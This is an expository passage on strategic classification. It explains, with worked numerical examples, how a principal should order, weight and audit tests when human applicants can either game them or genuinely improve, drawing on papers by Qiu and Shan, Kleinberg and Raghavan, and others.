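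If the joint agency's best tests are the raised ones, it does better by letting the agent choose the order. The raised tests are safe in both orders, and an agent who can choose is accepted if he can pass in at least one of them. With starting points spread evenly, the lost area falls from 0.631 to 0.577 at 60°, from 1.022 to 0.828 at 45°, and from 1.738 to 1.268 at 30°. Qiu and Shan prove that in this case at least one equilibrium between independent agencies accepts more qualified agents than the joint agency does with its best fixed order.

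This is compatible with the result that a fixed order is best, because that result assumes the agent can't communicate. An agent who chooses the order tells the principal something about where he starts. The choice works like a small menu, but unlike the menu of raised and tilted procedures, it doesn't reach the first best.

When the best first test is tilted, letting agents choose the order can allow unqualified ones to pass. For example, an unqualified candidate at (0.99, 2.25) falls just short of criterion B. If the tilted test comes first, passing costs him 1.01 and he gives up. If he can reverse the order, he passes the raised test A as he is and then reaches the tilted test at a cost of 0.57. Independent agencies therefore can't use this pair of tests. The value of controlling the order depends on how much the tilted test gains near the corner, and so again on where agents start.

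### If some false positives are acceptable

The results so far depend on a principal who would reject any number of qualified agents to avoid accepting one unqualified agent. That standard may suit licensing surgeons, but a company hiring junior staff would probably accept a few unqualified people to fill its posts.

Suppose a company gives both raised tests together and weighs false positives and false negatives equally. Qualified and unqualified candidates are spread evenly around the point (1, 1), out to a distance of L units, where L is at least 2. If the company lowers both requirements by a small distance δ, it accepts an additional area of about 4δ of qualified candidates near the corner and about 2(L − 2)δ of unqualified candidates along the two edges. Lowering the requirements is therefore worthwhile if L is below 4, so a company with many borderline candidates should not insist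 on having no false positives. Once the requirements are lower, a fixed order also begins to help some unqualified candidates, so it is no longer guaranteed to be better than simultaneous tests.

Qiu and Shan study the opposite priority, in which the principal must accept every qualified agent while accepting as few unqualified ones as possible. They prove that a fixed order still beats simultaneous testing if agents become rarer in the direction that one criterion rewards and more common in the direction that the other rewards. Without such a condition, which method is better depends on how agents are distributed. The case for a fixed order is thus much stronger for principals who can't tolerate false positives than for principals in general.

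### If the cost of gaming is uncertain

As with a single pass mark, a company that is unsure of the cost of faking and will accept no false positives has to set its tests for the lowest cost it thinks possible. When the company knows the cost, the raised tests reject qualified candidates only near the corner. If faking costs more than the company assumed, the tests also reject qualified candidates along the full length of both edges.

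The requirements also depend on the relative cost of faking each attribute. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) gives a general formula for how far an agent can raise a weighted score when some attributes cost less to fake than others. If management experience costs half as much to fake as scientific experience, a candidate can raise 4x2 − 3x1 by about 7.2 instead of 5. The requirement then has to rise from 6 to 8.2 for test A and from 2 to 3 for test B. The tilted test needs further adjustment, because its mirror argument holds only if the company measures both attributes in units of cost.

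Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also prove that a small mistake about relative costs can cause large errors. For any two different sets of relative costs in a broad class, they construct a population in which each set has a straight-line rule that makes no errors, but every rule that is perfect under one set is wrong half the time under the other. They chose this population to be as unfavourable as possible, so the result shows what can't be guaranteed, not how large errors typically are. They propose naming a range of plausible costs and choosing the rule whose worst error over that range is smallest.

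Even a principal who knows every cost has a problem if costs differ between people. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) points out that agents from different groups can then display the same attributes despite having different starting points. The near-optimal results that Hardt and colleagues proved for a single cost function no longer hold.

### If the principal might change its mind

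A fixed order helps the candidate at (1, 2.25) only if the company doesn't check test A again after he passes it. When he takes test B, he presents himself as (2, 2.25), which scores 3 on test A, below the required 6. An interviewer who noticed this might reject him for contradicting his CV. If he expects that, he has to satisfy both tests at once, at a cost of 1.25, so he gives up.

Officially repeating test A at the end would have the same effect. Qiu and Shan use this case to argue that more tests do not help against gaming. The repeat does not affect candidates who satisfy both tests together, but those who satisfy them one at a time have to do more gaming. The raised tests already exclude everyone unqualified, so the repeat can drive away only qualified candidates.

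The company also has to keep rejecting some people it could safely hire. Under the raised procedure, the candidate at (1, 1) can't fake enough to pass, so he has no reason to fake anything, and neither does anyone else who gives up. If the company reads their applications afterwards, it will find them honest and want to hire those who meet its real criteria. But if candidates expected this second look, someone at (0.5, 1) could fake half a unit of management experience to appear to be at (1, 1), fail the official tests and still get the job.

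## Ordering two tests when the agent improves

Qiu and Shan prove that when agents improve, a principal should give both tests together and set them at its real criteria. Giving the tests in a fixed order makes them easier to pass, which helps qualified agents get past the stringent tests used against gaming. But stringent tests aren't needed when agents improve, and a fixed order would let some of them pass without becoming qualified.

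The biotech company requires 4x2 − 3x1 ≥ 1 (criterion A) and x1 ≥ 1 (criterion B), where x1 is management experience and x2 is scientific experience, and it uses these criteria as its tests. Suppose a candidate starts at (0, 0), every change he makes is real, and each unit costs him 0.7. His shortest paths are the same as before, 1.414 units if he takes the tests together and 1.24 units if he takes test A first.

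| | Both together | A, then B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.99 | 0.868 |
| Gain after cost | 0.01 | 0.132 |
| Final attributes | (1, 1) | (1, 0.32) |
| Final score on criterion A (1 needed) | 1 | −1.72 |
| Qualified when accepted | Yes | No |

In the second case he really acquires the management experience, but he lacks the scientific experience that should go with it. He passed test A when he had done little management, and he would fail it now. If he had gamed the tests instead, he would have been a false positive under both procedures.

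### Why testing both together works

The proof that simultaneous tests at the real criteria reach the first best takes only a few lines:

- Everyone who passes meets both criteria at that moment, and the changes are real, so there are no false positives.
- Everyone who was qualified at the start passes without doing anything.
- Everyone who can become qualified for no more than passing is worth does so, because there is no other way to pass.
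- Everyone else would have to spend more than passing is worth to become qualified. No procedure could persuade them to do that, so the principal is right to reject them.

This argument holds for any number of criteria, regardless of where agents start, what their changes cost or whether the criteria have straight boundaries. Since the procedure makes no errors of either kind, it doesn't matter which kind the principal considers worse. Qiu and Shan confirm that the same procedure is best for a principal that must accept every qualified agent. The best procedure for that principal depended on the population when agents could game the tests.

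If a company used its defence against gaming here, candidates who could have become qualified wouldn't try. At a cost of 1 per unit, that defence raises the requirements to 4x2 − 3x1 ≥ 6 and x1 ≥ 2, which makes passing not worthwhile for anyone unqualified. The company would hire only people who were qualified from the start, and would make some of them acquire experience it doesn't need.

### What goes wrong in a fixed order

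From here on, each unit of change again costs 1 unless another rate is given. If the angle θ between the criteria is below 90°, no pair of tests in a fixed order can reach the first best. To see why, take a candidate who starts exactly one unit short of criterion A, far from the corner where the two boundaries meet. He is just willing to move that far, so a stricter test would lose him. The same holds for criterion B. Looser tests would accept unqualified people, so the company has to use the criteria themselves as its tests.

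But those tests can also pass an unqualified candidate when θ is below 90°. A candidate who starts on A's boundary and fails B can pass test A without changing. The shortest route to passing B then takes him out of A's pass region, so he ends up unqualified. When θ is 90° or more, passing the tests in turn never takes less effort than passing both at once, so a fixed order works as well as testing both together.

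Qiu and Shan point out that the principal can keep out unqualified agents by making one test stricter. If test A comes first, the company can raise it to 4x2 − 3x1 ≥ 4 and leave test B at x1 ≥ 1. A candidate at (0, 1) just passes the raised test and can gain at most the one unit of management experience he needs for test B, so he finishes at (1, 1), barely qualified. Anyone else who passes both tests in that order finishes at the same point or with more scientific experience. Raising test B instead would not help, because a candidate who moved from A's boundary to pass test B would still end up failing criterion A.

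The company has to move the first test's boundary by cos θ, which is 0.6 units here, compared with a full unit to guard against gaming. A candidate at (6, 4), who is 0.6 units short of criterion A, would become qualified if the company gave both tests together, but he gives up because the raised test is 1.2 units away. Far from the corner, the company loses everyone who starts more than 0.4 units short of criterion A. If starting points are spread evenly, that is 60% of the people along this edge who would otherwise have become qualified.

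The company could put test B first instead, raising it to x1 ≥ 1.6 and leaving test A at the criterion. The losses would then fall on people short of management experience, so the better order depends on which group is larger.

### Keeping the order secret

If the company can't give both tests together, it can toss a fair coin to decide which comes first and never reveal the result. A candidate who tries to satisfy one test at a time fails if he guesses the order wrong, while one who meets both criteria before the first test and continues to meet them passes in either order. Qiu and Shan prove that this procedure reaches the first best, using the real criteria as the tests, if θ is at least 30°.

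The threshold comes from comparing two strategies. Suppose an agent is on the boundary of test A, fails test B, and is a distance r from the corner. Moving to the corner reduces his payoff by r and guarantees acceptance, so he gains 1 − r. Waiting for the first test and then moving straight to B reduces his payoff by only r sin θ, but it gets him accepted only if A came first, so he gains ½ − r sin θ on average.

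He prefers two steps only if they are better than doing nothing and better than going to the corner:

r sin θ < ½ and r(1 − sin θ) > ½.

The first condition requires r to be below 1/(2 sin θ), and the second requires it to be above 1/(2(1 − sin θ)). Both can hold only if sin θ is smaller than 1 − sin θ, so sin θ must be below ½ and θ below 30°.

Checking agents on a boundary is enough because they gain the most from taking two steps. By the reflection argument, a two-step path costs at least sin θ times as much as the one-step path, and agents on a boundary reach that minimum. When θ is at least 30°, everyone who passes therefore meets both criteria at once, as in a joint test.

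The coin can be biased if the criteria conflict less. When the more likely order has probability q, the same calculation gives the condition sin θ ≥ q. In the biotech example, sin θ is 0.8, so the company could put one test first up to 80% of the time. A fixed order means q = 1, which gives the 90° condition again.

Qiu and Shan show that a threshold angle also exists for many other cost functions, but give no general formula for it. With straight-line distance, the company must measure the angle with both axes in units of cost. In the earlier bank example, a secret order would reach the first best if capital and liquid assets cost the same to add (an angle of about 88°), but not if capital cost a hundred times as much (about 18°).

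### Why the company must not reveal the first test

Suppose a candidate starts at (0.28, 0.46), which is on A's boundary and 0.9 units from the corner. The company uses its real criteria as tests.

| Procedure | What the candidate does | Average gain | Qualified if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | Moves to (1, 1) for 0.9 | 0.10 | Yes |
| A, then B | Waits, then moves to (1, 0.46) for 0.72 | 0.28 | No |
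| B, then A | Moves to (1, 1) for 0.9 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Coin toss, never revealed | Moves to (1, 1) for 0.9 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Coin toss, revealed after the first test | Waits, and moves to (1, 0.46) only if A came first | 0.14 | No |

If the toss that decides the order of the tests is secret, an agent who tries to pass them in turn spends 0.72 for a half chance of success, an average loss of 0.22. If the company reveals the first test, he can avoid spending the 0.72 when that test is B, so waiting to see which test comes first is better for him than becoming qualified.

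The problem arises at every angle below 90°. An agent on A's boundary who is slightly more than one unit from the corner would have to move too far to become qualified. If the toss is revealed, he can still wait to see the order of the tests, and half the time he is accepted without being qualified.

Stricter tests can prevent this, but Qiu and Shan prove that the best fixed order is then at least as good as the toss. Under a revealed toss, an agent for whom the second move is barely worthwhile will wait and then make it, so the tests are safe only if he ends up qualified. If the same tests are given in a fixed order, everyone who passes both finishes between that agent's final position and the corner of the tests. Both points are qualified, and so is everything between them, so the tests are safe in either fixed order. The better order therefore does at least as well as a toss between the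 two.

Keeping the order of the tests secret is demanding in practice. If a candidate who could only have passed test A hears that he passed the first round, he knows that A came first. The company therefore has to withhold the first result and give everyone both tests. It can no longer save money by rejecting people early, although Cohen and colleagues give smaller and cheaper steps as a main reason for testing in stages.

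The two tests also have to look alike to the agents. Qiu and Shan assume that agents don't know which aspect of their ability a test evaluates, and compare this to a maths exam that might assess either mathematical thinking or mastery of tools. That assumption may suit two parts of a written exam, but a candidate can easily tell a CV check from an interview.

### When the criteria conflict sharply

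When the angle is below 30°, some agents prefer to gamble on the order of the tests. If a fair secret coin toss decides the order, agents on a boundary do so at these distances from the corner.

| Angle between the criteria | Distances at which agents gamble |
|---|---|
| 30° | None |
| 25° | 0.87 to 1.18 |
| 20° | 0.76 to 1.46 |
| 10° | 0.61 to 2.88 |

At 20°, for example, an agent one unit from the corner would spend the whole value of passing to become qualified. He can instead spend 0.34 on a 50% chance of passing unqualified, for an average gain of 0.16. Under a joint test, agents closer than one unit would have become qualified, and those further away would have given up. Now half of those further away pass unqualified.

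Qiu and Shan make the secret toss safe by raising both tests by half a unit. A half chance of acceptance is worth only ½, so an agent who passes the tests in turn will move no more than half a unit after passing the first. That agent will therefore still meet the first test's original criterion. But the higher requirements exclude agents who start more than half a unit short of either criterion.

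The alternative is a fixed order with one stringent test. At 20°, the first test has to be 0.94 units stricter than the real criterion, and the second can stay at the real criterion. The secret toss loses half of the potential improvers along each edge, while the fixed order loses nearly all of them along one edge and none along the other, so which is better depends on where agents start. Testing both together still reaches the first best, however sharply the criteria conflict.

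### Repeating the first test

When agents game the tests, repeating test A at the end can only drive away qualified candidates. The repeat can help when agents improve and the company can't test both criteria together. Suppose the company announces the order A, B, A and sets every test at its real criterion. The candidate who starts at (0, 0) could reach (1, 0.32) by a path of 1.24 units, but he would then need another 0.54 to pass test A again. Going straight to (1, 1) is shorter, at 1.41 units. At the earlier rate of 0.7 a unit, that costs him 0.99, so he takes the direct path and becomes qualified.

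A second reflection shows when this works. An agent who starts on A's boundary and passes the tests in turn has to travel to B's boundary and back to A's. Reflecting the return leg in B's boundary turns the path into a journey across an angle of 2θ. If 2θ is at least 90°, the shortest route goes through the corner, where the agent meets both criteria. Three tests in a known order therefore reach the first best if θ is at least 45°, as it is in the biotech example. Adding test B once more lowers the threshold to 30°, the same as for the secret toss.

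Unlike the secret toss, this procedure lets the company tell candidates their results and reject people after each round. But the company has to pay for the extra tests, and candidates must be able to keep their attributes from one test to the next at no cost. Qiu and Shan note that extra tests can't improve on a joint procedure, which already reaches the first best.

### What the principal needs to know

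A company that gives both tests together doesn't need to know what improvement costs. At a rate of 0.7, the candidate at (0, 0) becomes qualified and gets the job. At 0.75, becoming qualified would cost him 1.06, so he stays as he is and the company rejects him. The same tests give the right decision in both cases. When candidates can game the tests instead, the right tests depend on the cost of faking.

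This advantage shrinks when the company has to test in stages. To use a fair secret toss, the company has to know the relative costs of the attributes, which determine the angle, but it doesn't need to know the overall cost rate. To use the fixed order with one stringent test, it has to know both. For example, if the rate falls from 1 to 0.7, the first requirement has to rise from 4 to about 5.3.

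All of these procedures require the company to know its real criteria. Mistakes about them can be serious because people who improve usually stop as soon as they can pass. Suppose the only true requirement is one unit of management experience. If the company sets the mark at 0.9, everyone who improves stops there and remains unqualified. If it sets the mark at 1.1, everyone who improves is qualified, and the company loses only the people who start between 0 and 0.1. If starting levels are evenly spread, that is a tenth of the people it could have led to become qualified.

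Research on learning a rule from examples also favours caution. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) studies a learner that picks, from a class of possible rules, the one that accepts the smallest set fitting the examples. That set can contain some mistakes as long as agents do not move to the places where it is wrong. Naggita gives an extreme case in which every agent can become anything. A rule that accepts only one type of agent, known to be qualified, then makes no errors, because everyone else improves to match it. If the same agents were gaming and half of them were qualified, every rule would be wrong about at least half of them.

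The preference for strictness partly reflects how these models count errors. *PAC Learning with Improvements* does not count it as an error when a rule demands unnecessary effort from qualified agents or is too strict for someone who could have become qualified. A training college that wants as many people as possible to qualify would count both as errors and accept more risk of setting the pass mark too low.

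Naggita notes that a wrong rule can even make qualified people worse when it rejects people who are qualified and accepts attributes that don't qualify. If the biotech company mistakenly required x1 ≥ 2 and 4x2 − 3x1 ≥ −2, a qualified candidate at (1, 1) could pass by adding a unit of management experience. At (2, 1), he would score −2 on the true criterion A and no longer be qualified.

### When the assumptions fail

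The case for joint testing requires both criteria to apply to the same attributes, but the tests need not take place in the same room. Two examiners who mark the same portfolio separately are giving simultaneous tests if the applicant can't revise it in between. Interviews on different days are harder to make simultaneous. Qiu and Shan assume that candidates can keep their attributes unchanged between tests without effort, but this may take effort too. The candidate at (0, 0) gains only 0.01 by becoming qualified at a cost rate of 0.7, so he would give up if keeping his new attributes until a second test cost him 0.02.

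Improvement also has to last. Cohen and colleagues describe a student who crams between exams. If he forgets maths while learning history, he can pass both exams without ever knowing both subjects at once, even though the two requirements don't conflict. A joint exam would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop him from forgetting afterwards.

Even slight forgetting matters because people who improve tend to stop exactly at the requirement. If the candidate who reaches (1, 1) later loses a tenth of what he gained, he falls to (0.9, 0.9) and fails both criteria. The company could allow for this by requiring about 1.11 units of each kind of experience, but reaching that level would cost him 1.10 at the rate of 0.7, more than the job is worth to him.

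Finally, the whole change has to be real. The candidate at (6, 4) has too much management experience for his level of scientific experience. His shortest route to criterion A ends at (5.64, 4.48), which requires losing some management experience as well as gaining scientific experience. He can't undo years as a manager, but he can leave some of them off his CV. If he does that and really gains the scientific experience, he passes both tests with true attributes of (6, 4.48), but his true score on criterion A is −0.08, short of the 1 he needs. To become qualified without hiding anything, he would need to gain 0.75 units of scientific experience instead of 0.48.

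## When the agent can choose between gaming and improving

The best procedure when agents game is quite different from the best one when they improve, so a principal must know which they will do to choose correctly. Often agents can do either, and their choice depends partly on the test. But in an example from Qiu and Shan, faking a one-unit change in an attribute costs an agent 0.2, while really making the change costs 0.5. Both changes look the same to the principal, so Qiu and Shan conclude that every agent games, whatever the procedure. The principal then has to defend against gaming by using stringent tests in a fixed order.

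Suppose a test has a single pass mark, the real requirement is 50 points, passing is worth 1, and the two costs apply to each point. An agent will then fake at most five points or learn at most two. The principal therefore has to set the mark at 55 to keep out fakers, but could set it at 50 if agents could commit to improving.

| Starting score | Gain after costs: mark of 55, agents game | Gain after costs: mark of 50, agents bound to improve |
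|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 51 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 54 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody does worse in the last column, and everyone who starts between 48 and 55 does better. But agents can't commit to not faking, so if the principal lowered the mark to 50, an agent at 49 would fake the missing point for 0.2 instead of learning it for 0.5.

In this example, raising any attribute takes less effort by gaming than by improving. Many real tests measure several features, and gaming that raises one may not raise the others.

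### Studying, cheating and copying

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a principal can get agents to put their effort where it wants. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The principal can't see the actions, only features that the actions raise. Feature i has the value

F_i = f_i(α_1i x_1 + α_2i x_2 + …),

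where x_j is the effort spent on action j, α_ji is how much a unit of that effort contributes to the feature, and f_i is an increasing function that may flatten out. The principal publishes a rule that turns the features into a score, and the agent chooses the actions that give the highest score.

Their main example is a class with a test and homework. A student can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework from the internet. An hour of studying adds two marks to the test and two to the homework, an hour of cheating adds three to the test, and an hour of copying adds three to the homework. The functions f_i are straight lines here. So for each hour spent, cheating and copying each add more marks than studying does to the one piece of work they affect.

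The teacher can still get students to study by making the test and the homework each count for half of the grade. An hour of studying then raises the grade by two marks, while an hour of cheating or copying raises it by only 1.5. Studying remains the best use of time as long as neither counts for more than two thirds of the grade, but everyone would cheat if the test alone decided it.

Whether any such weights exist depends on how easily a student can replace studying. To match an hour of studying, he needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. If cheating and copying were easier, he might need less than an hour.

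| Marks per hour of cheating or copying | Time needed to replace an hour of studying | Weights on the test that make studying best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 minutes | 33% to 67% |
| 4 | 60 minutes | 50% only |
| 5 | 48 minutes | None |

In the last row, a student who studies for an hour could get the same marks by gaming the test for 48 minutes, then use the other 12 to get more. He would therefore game the test instead of studying under any monotone grading rule, meaning any rule under which higher marks never hurt and there is always some mark worth raising.

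### Why a weighted sum is enough

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any monotone rule can induce a given division of effort, a weighted sum of the features can do so too. The proof turns the question about replacing effort into a question about weights. The least effort that replaces one unit of action j is the solution to

minimise y_1 + y_2 + …, subject to α_1i y_1 + α_2i y_2 + … ≥ α_ji for every feature i,

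where y_k is the effort moved to action k. Every linear programme of this kind has a twin, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual looks for weights β_i on the features:

maximise β_1 α_j1 + β_2 α_j2 + …, subject to no action earning more than 1 per unit of effort.

If the agent can't replace a unit of action j with less than one unit of other effort, the first problem has the value 1, and therefore so does the second. This means there is a rule whose weights give action j a score of 1 and no other action a higher score. When cheating and copying add five marks an hour, the weights can be at most 0.2 each, and studying earns only 0.8, which is the same 48 minutes written as a fraction of an hour.

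Whether the principal can induce an action depends only on the rates α. The weights that induce it can also depend on the budget and on how quickly each feature flattens out as effort increases. For example, if test marks rise more slowly after the first few hours, the teacher may have to give the test more weight.

Sometimes a principal can induce either of two actions but not both. Suppose an hour of French practice adds three marks to a French test, an hour of Spanish practice adds three to a Spanish test, and an hour spent on general exam tricks adds two to each. If the teacher counts only the French test, students practise French. If the teacher averages the two tests, an hour of practising either language earns 1.5 marks and an hour on tricks earns two, so students work on tricks instead. With many actions, finding the largest set that a principal can induce together is computationally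 hard.

The theorem assumes that all agents convert effort into features at the same rates. Alon and colleagues later dropped this assumption and, according to Ahmadi and colleagues, found that rules other than weighted sums can then do better. Kleinberg and Raghavan left open what happens when the only results are pass and fail. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies that case, with more general costs and agents who may not fully understand the rule or what their effort achieves.

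The classroom example shows why pass-fail rules are harder. Suppose a student needs six marks on the test and six on the homework. If he starts with none, he will study for three hours, since cheating on the test and copying the homework would take four. But if he already has six marks for homework, he needs only the test, which takes two hours of cheating or three of studying, so he will cheat. If the teacher instead required an average of six, this student would start with an average of three. He could raise it to six with an hour and a half of studying or two hours of cheating, so he would study. Separate requirements can therefore encourage gaming by agents who have only one left to meet. The drawback of an average is that good homework can make up for a poor test.

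### What the principal has to know about causes

The teacher in this example knows that studying produces learning and copying doesn't. Miller and colleagues gave a short proof that any method for finding rules that induce improvement must contain this kind of causal knowledge.

Suppose their software company knows that open-source contributions and programming skill are directly linked, but not which causes the other. The company can give the method an artificial problem in which applicants can change their contributions freely but can't change anything else, and ask for a rule that raises skill. Such a rule exists if contributions build skill, but if skill leads people to contribute, no rule based on contributions can raise it. The method has to find a rule in the first case and report failure in the second, so the company can tell from the result which causes the other.

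Several models, including the one Milli and colleagues used to study the burden of raised thresholds, assume that a change costs more the more it raises true quality, and costs nothing if it doesn't raise quality. Miller and colleagues also show that anyone who can write down such a cost function can already tell which features cause quality and which only signal it. In a linear model, they can do this by checking the cost of raising and of lowering each feature. If both costs are zero, the feature isn't a cause.

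A principal that can't run an experiment to learn which features make people more qualified has to choose between the risk of accepting gamers and the risk of losing people who would have improved. If it can't tolerate false positives, it should treat a feature as open to gaming until it has evidence that raising it helps. A principal that mainly wants more qualified people might instead reward the feature, at least long enough to learn whether raising it helps.

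### Offering several ways to qualify

Ahmadi and colleagues give a method that a principal can use to find this out while running the test. They consider a school that offers several routes to a diploma. Each student takes the route that costs him least, and only some students can get through a given route by gaming. In the small example below, which has three students, each entry gives the route's cost to the student and whether he would be qualified at the end.

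| Student | Exam | Coursework | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.3, not qualified | Out of reach | 0.6, qualified |
| Ben | Out of reach | 0.2, qualified | Out of reach |
| Chloe | Out of reach | 0.7, not qualified | 0.4, qualified |

The school starts by offering all three routes. Ana games the exam, so the school drops it. She then takes the internship, and all three students end up qualified. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that dropping every route that someone games, until nobody games, produces as many qualified graduates as possible without any false positives. Each dropped route was the easiest for some gamer among those still on offer, and it would still be his easiest in any smaller selection that included it. He would game it again, so no selection without false positives can include it.

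Offering fewer routes isn't always safer. If the school also dropped the internship, Ana would get no diploma and Chloe would game the coursework.

The school can start without knowing the table. It offers all the routes, checks whether the students who pass are really qualified, and drops a route whenever it finds one who isn't. With ten routes, it can stop after 106 randomly drawn students in a row without a false positive. With 95% confidence, the final selection then gives diplomas to unqualified students in at most 5% of the population, and the share of students it qualifies is at most five percentage points below that of the best safe selection. In the worst case, this takes about 1,060 students. Most of the effort goes into checking true quality, which the test was meant to make unnecessary, but the school has to do this only during the trial.

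The problem becomes much harder to compute if the school allows up to some fixed number of unqualified graduates (false positives). Finding the best selection is then NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

### Changing the weights or raising the mark

In Ahmadi and colleagues' linear model, which separates gaming features from improvement features, each agent raises the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. If the principal's real criterion makes that an improvement feature, the principal should use that criterion. This can happen even when gaming costs less per unit. If gaming costs 0.2 and improving costs 0.5, agents improve when the improvement feature has three times the weight, because 3/0.5 is more than 1/0.2.

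Now suppose both features count equally, as in the earlier example of a bank that requires a total of 8 from money management (which applicants can really improve) and card use (which they can only game). Applicants will game their card use. The bank could raise the requirement by the five units they can afford to fake, to 13. Everyone who was qualified at the start then gets a loan, and nobody improves. Or it could cut the weight on card use to 0.4, in proportion to the costs, and require

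money management + 0.4 × card use ≥ 8.

Gaming and improving now take the same effort, and in the model, indifferent agents improve. A weight slightly below 0.4 would make them prefer improving. If neither feature can be negative, anyone who reaches this mark by improving has a true total of at least 8.

| Applicant (management, cards) | Real criterion | Requirement raised to 13 | Card weight cut to 0.4 |
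|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1), unqualified | Games and gets the loan | Rejected | Improves by 1.6 units and gets the loan, now qualified |
| (4, 3), unqualified | Games and gets the loan | Rejected | Rejected, though one unit of improvement would have been enough |
| (3, 6), qualified | Gets the loan | Games and gets the loan | Rejected |

The new weights produce some improvement, but they exclude people whose strength is in the feature that others can fake. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, with one feature of each kind, when the real criterion encourages gaming, the linear rule that maximizes true positives minus false positives is either the raised criterion or a rule whose weights are proportional to the costs. Which rule is better, and where to set the mark in the second case, depends on how many applicants are like the one at (6, 1) and how many are like the one at (3, 6).

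When agents can also improve, lowering the weight can turn gaming into improvement, whereas it only reduced gaming when the aim was to get accurate estimates from gamed data. The change is sudden, and at any card weight above 0.4, everyone who moves still games.

### Learning a rule from examples

A principal that doesn't know its real requirement may have to estimate it from past cases. *PAC Learning with Improvements* shows that improvement can make up for the estimation error. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the unknown requirement is 50, and agents can improve by ten points. The principal sets the passing mark at the lowest score of any qualified agent in the past cases. If that mark is from 50 to 60, everyone who passes is qualified, and everyone who was qualified at the start can reach it. With 29 past cases, the principal has a 95% chance of setting such a mark. If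 agents couldn't respond, the same principal would need about 299 cases to be 95% sure of an error below 1%, and no number of cases would guarantee zero error.

The guarantee fails if agents can game the test instead of improving. If the passing mark is 55 and agents can fake ten points, those who start between 45 and 50 get in without being qualified. A principal that isn't sure agents will improve therefore can't rely on them to correct its mistakes.

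The researchers also tested cautious rules on census income data, records of online university students, law school data and a synthetic data set. They fitted a decision tree to each full data set and used it to define who was truly qualified. They trained neural networks on 70% of the cases and let the rejected cases among the other 30% change certain features within a fixed budget. In training, they penalised false positives and false negatives equally for some networks and penalised false positives more heavily for others, with weights of up to 8.

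The cautious networks started with more errors, mostly because they rejected qualified people, but their errors fell quickly as the budget grew, in some cases to zero. Most of the drop came with budgets of up to 2 on the paper's scale. For the standard networks, people who moved to places where the network was wrong mostly cancelled the gains from people who became qualified. Training networks to be cautious also worked better than training them normally and then accepting only cases with a predicted chance above 90%.

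These agents were simulated, and any move into the region the decision tree classified as qualified counted as improvement. The experiment therefore shows that caution helps if changing the features changes the outcome. It didn't test whether raising a recorded value in the law school data would have made anyone a better lawyer.

In the model of Shrivastava and colleagues, an agent who moves to a new score takes on the success rate of people already there, so improvement is uncertain. Suppose borrowers with a score of 50 have a 50% chance of repaying, and those with a score of 58 have an 83% chance. A borrower who would have defaulted at 50 then has about a two-thirds chance of repaying if he moves to 58. In the remaining third of cases, his score changes but he still defaults, so the model covers both improvement and gaming.

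They prove that, with a single score, the mark with the fewest errors lies between the best mark when nobody responds and the best mark when everyone games. For example, suppose the chance of repaying follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the two points above, scores are spread evenly, and borrowers can raise their scores by up to ten points. Those two marks are then 50 and 60, and the mark with the fewest errors is about 58. It is well above 50 because raising the mark makes every borrower who moves up to reach it more likely to repay. A lender that gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default would choose about 57.

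Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that a principal that can't work out the best rule should use the one designed for gaming instead of the one that ignores how agents respond. Their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data support this, but the advice depends on how they count errors. If the requirement is a sharp line at 50 instead of a gradual curve, every pass mark from 50 to 60 produces no errors by their measure, even though the higher pass marks lead fewer people to become qualified.

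### Whether to make gaming harder first

A principal can use Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition to decide whether to redesign its test or start by monitoring agents more closely. If agents can't replace the desired effort with a smaller amount of gaming, some set of weights will get them to put in that effort, and the principal may not need to monitor anyone. If they can, no monotone rule will do so until gaming becomes harder or improving becomes easier. Qiu and Shan's example is the second case, because on every attribute, gaming that costs 0.2 replaces improvement that costs 0.5.

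The teacher whose students gain five marks an hour from cheating on the test or copying homework is in the same position, but doesn't have to stop both. If supervising the test cuts the return on cheating to one mark an hour, studying becomes the best choice as long as homework counts for at most 40% of the grade. With equal weights, supervision wouldn't be enough, because students would switch to copying their homework, which would raise the grade by 2.5 marks an hour compared with two for studying.

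With a single score, making gaming harder helps somewhat right away, but the agent doesn't improve until gaming is harder than improving. The table again uses the requirement of 50 points.

| Cost per point of gaming | Cost per point of improving | Response | Right mark | Who ends up qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Game | 55 | Those who start at 50 or above |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | Game | 52.5 | Those who start at 50 or above |
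| Just over 0.5 | 0.5 | Improve | 50 | Those who start at 48 or above |
| 0.2 | Just under 0.2 | Improve | 50 | Those who start at 45 or above |

Doubling the cost of gaming halves the number of qualified people who have to fake points, but nobody learns anything. In the last row, making improvement cheaper, for instance with free courses, also gets agents to stop gaming, and it brings in more than twice as many newly qualified people as making gaming expensive. Testing people repeatedly can have a similar effect, because they can reuse what they have learned. Which approach is better depends on what the courses and the monitoring would cost the principal.

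Monitoring often works by catching some gamers rather than by increasing the effort needed to fake each point. Suppose the principal keeps the pass mark at 50, checks the true quality of a random 30% of those who pass, and rejects anyone found to be unqualified. An agent less than one point short will improve, because certain acceptance is worth the extra effort. One who is between 1 and 3.5 points short will game and hope to escape the check, and anyone further away will do nothing. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds a similar division in a more general model, where an agent's starting point also determines whether he improves, games or does nothing. At one of the boundaries, agents switch from improving, which guarantees acceptance, to gaming, which takes less effort but may fail.

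If the principal checks 60% of those who pass, no agent has a reason to game the test, and the pass mark of 50 achieves the first best. The required share is one minus the ratio of the cost of gaming to the cost of improving, 1 − 0.2/0.5. If starting scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the principal must check 31 of every 100 applicants.

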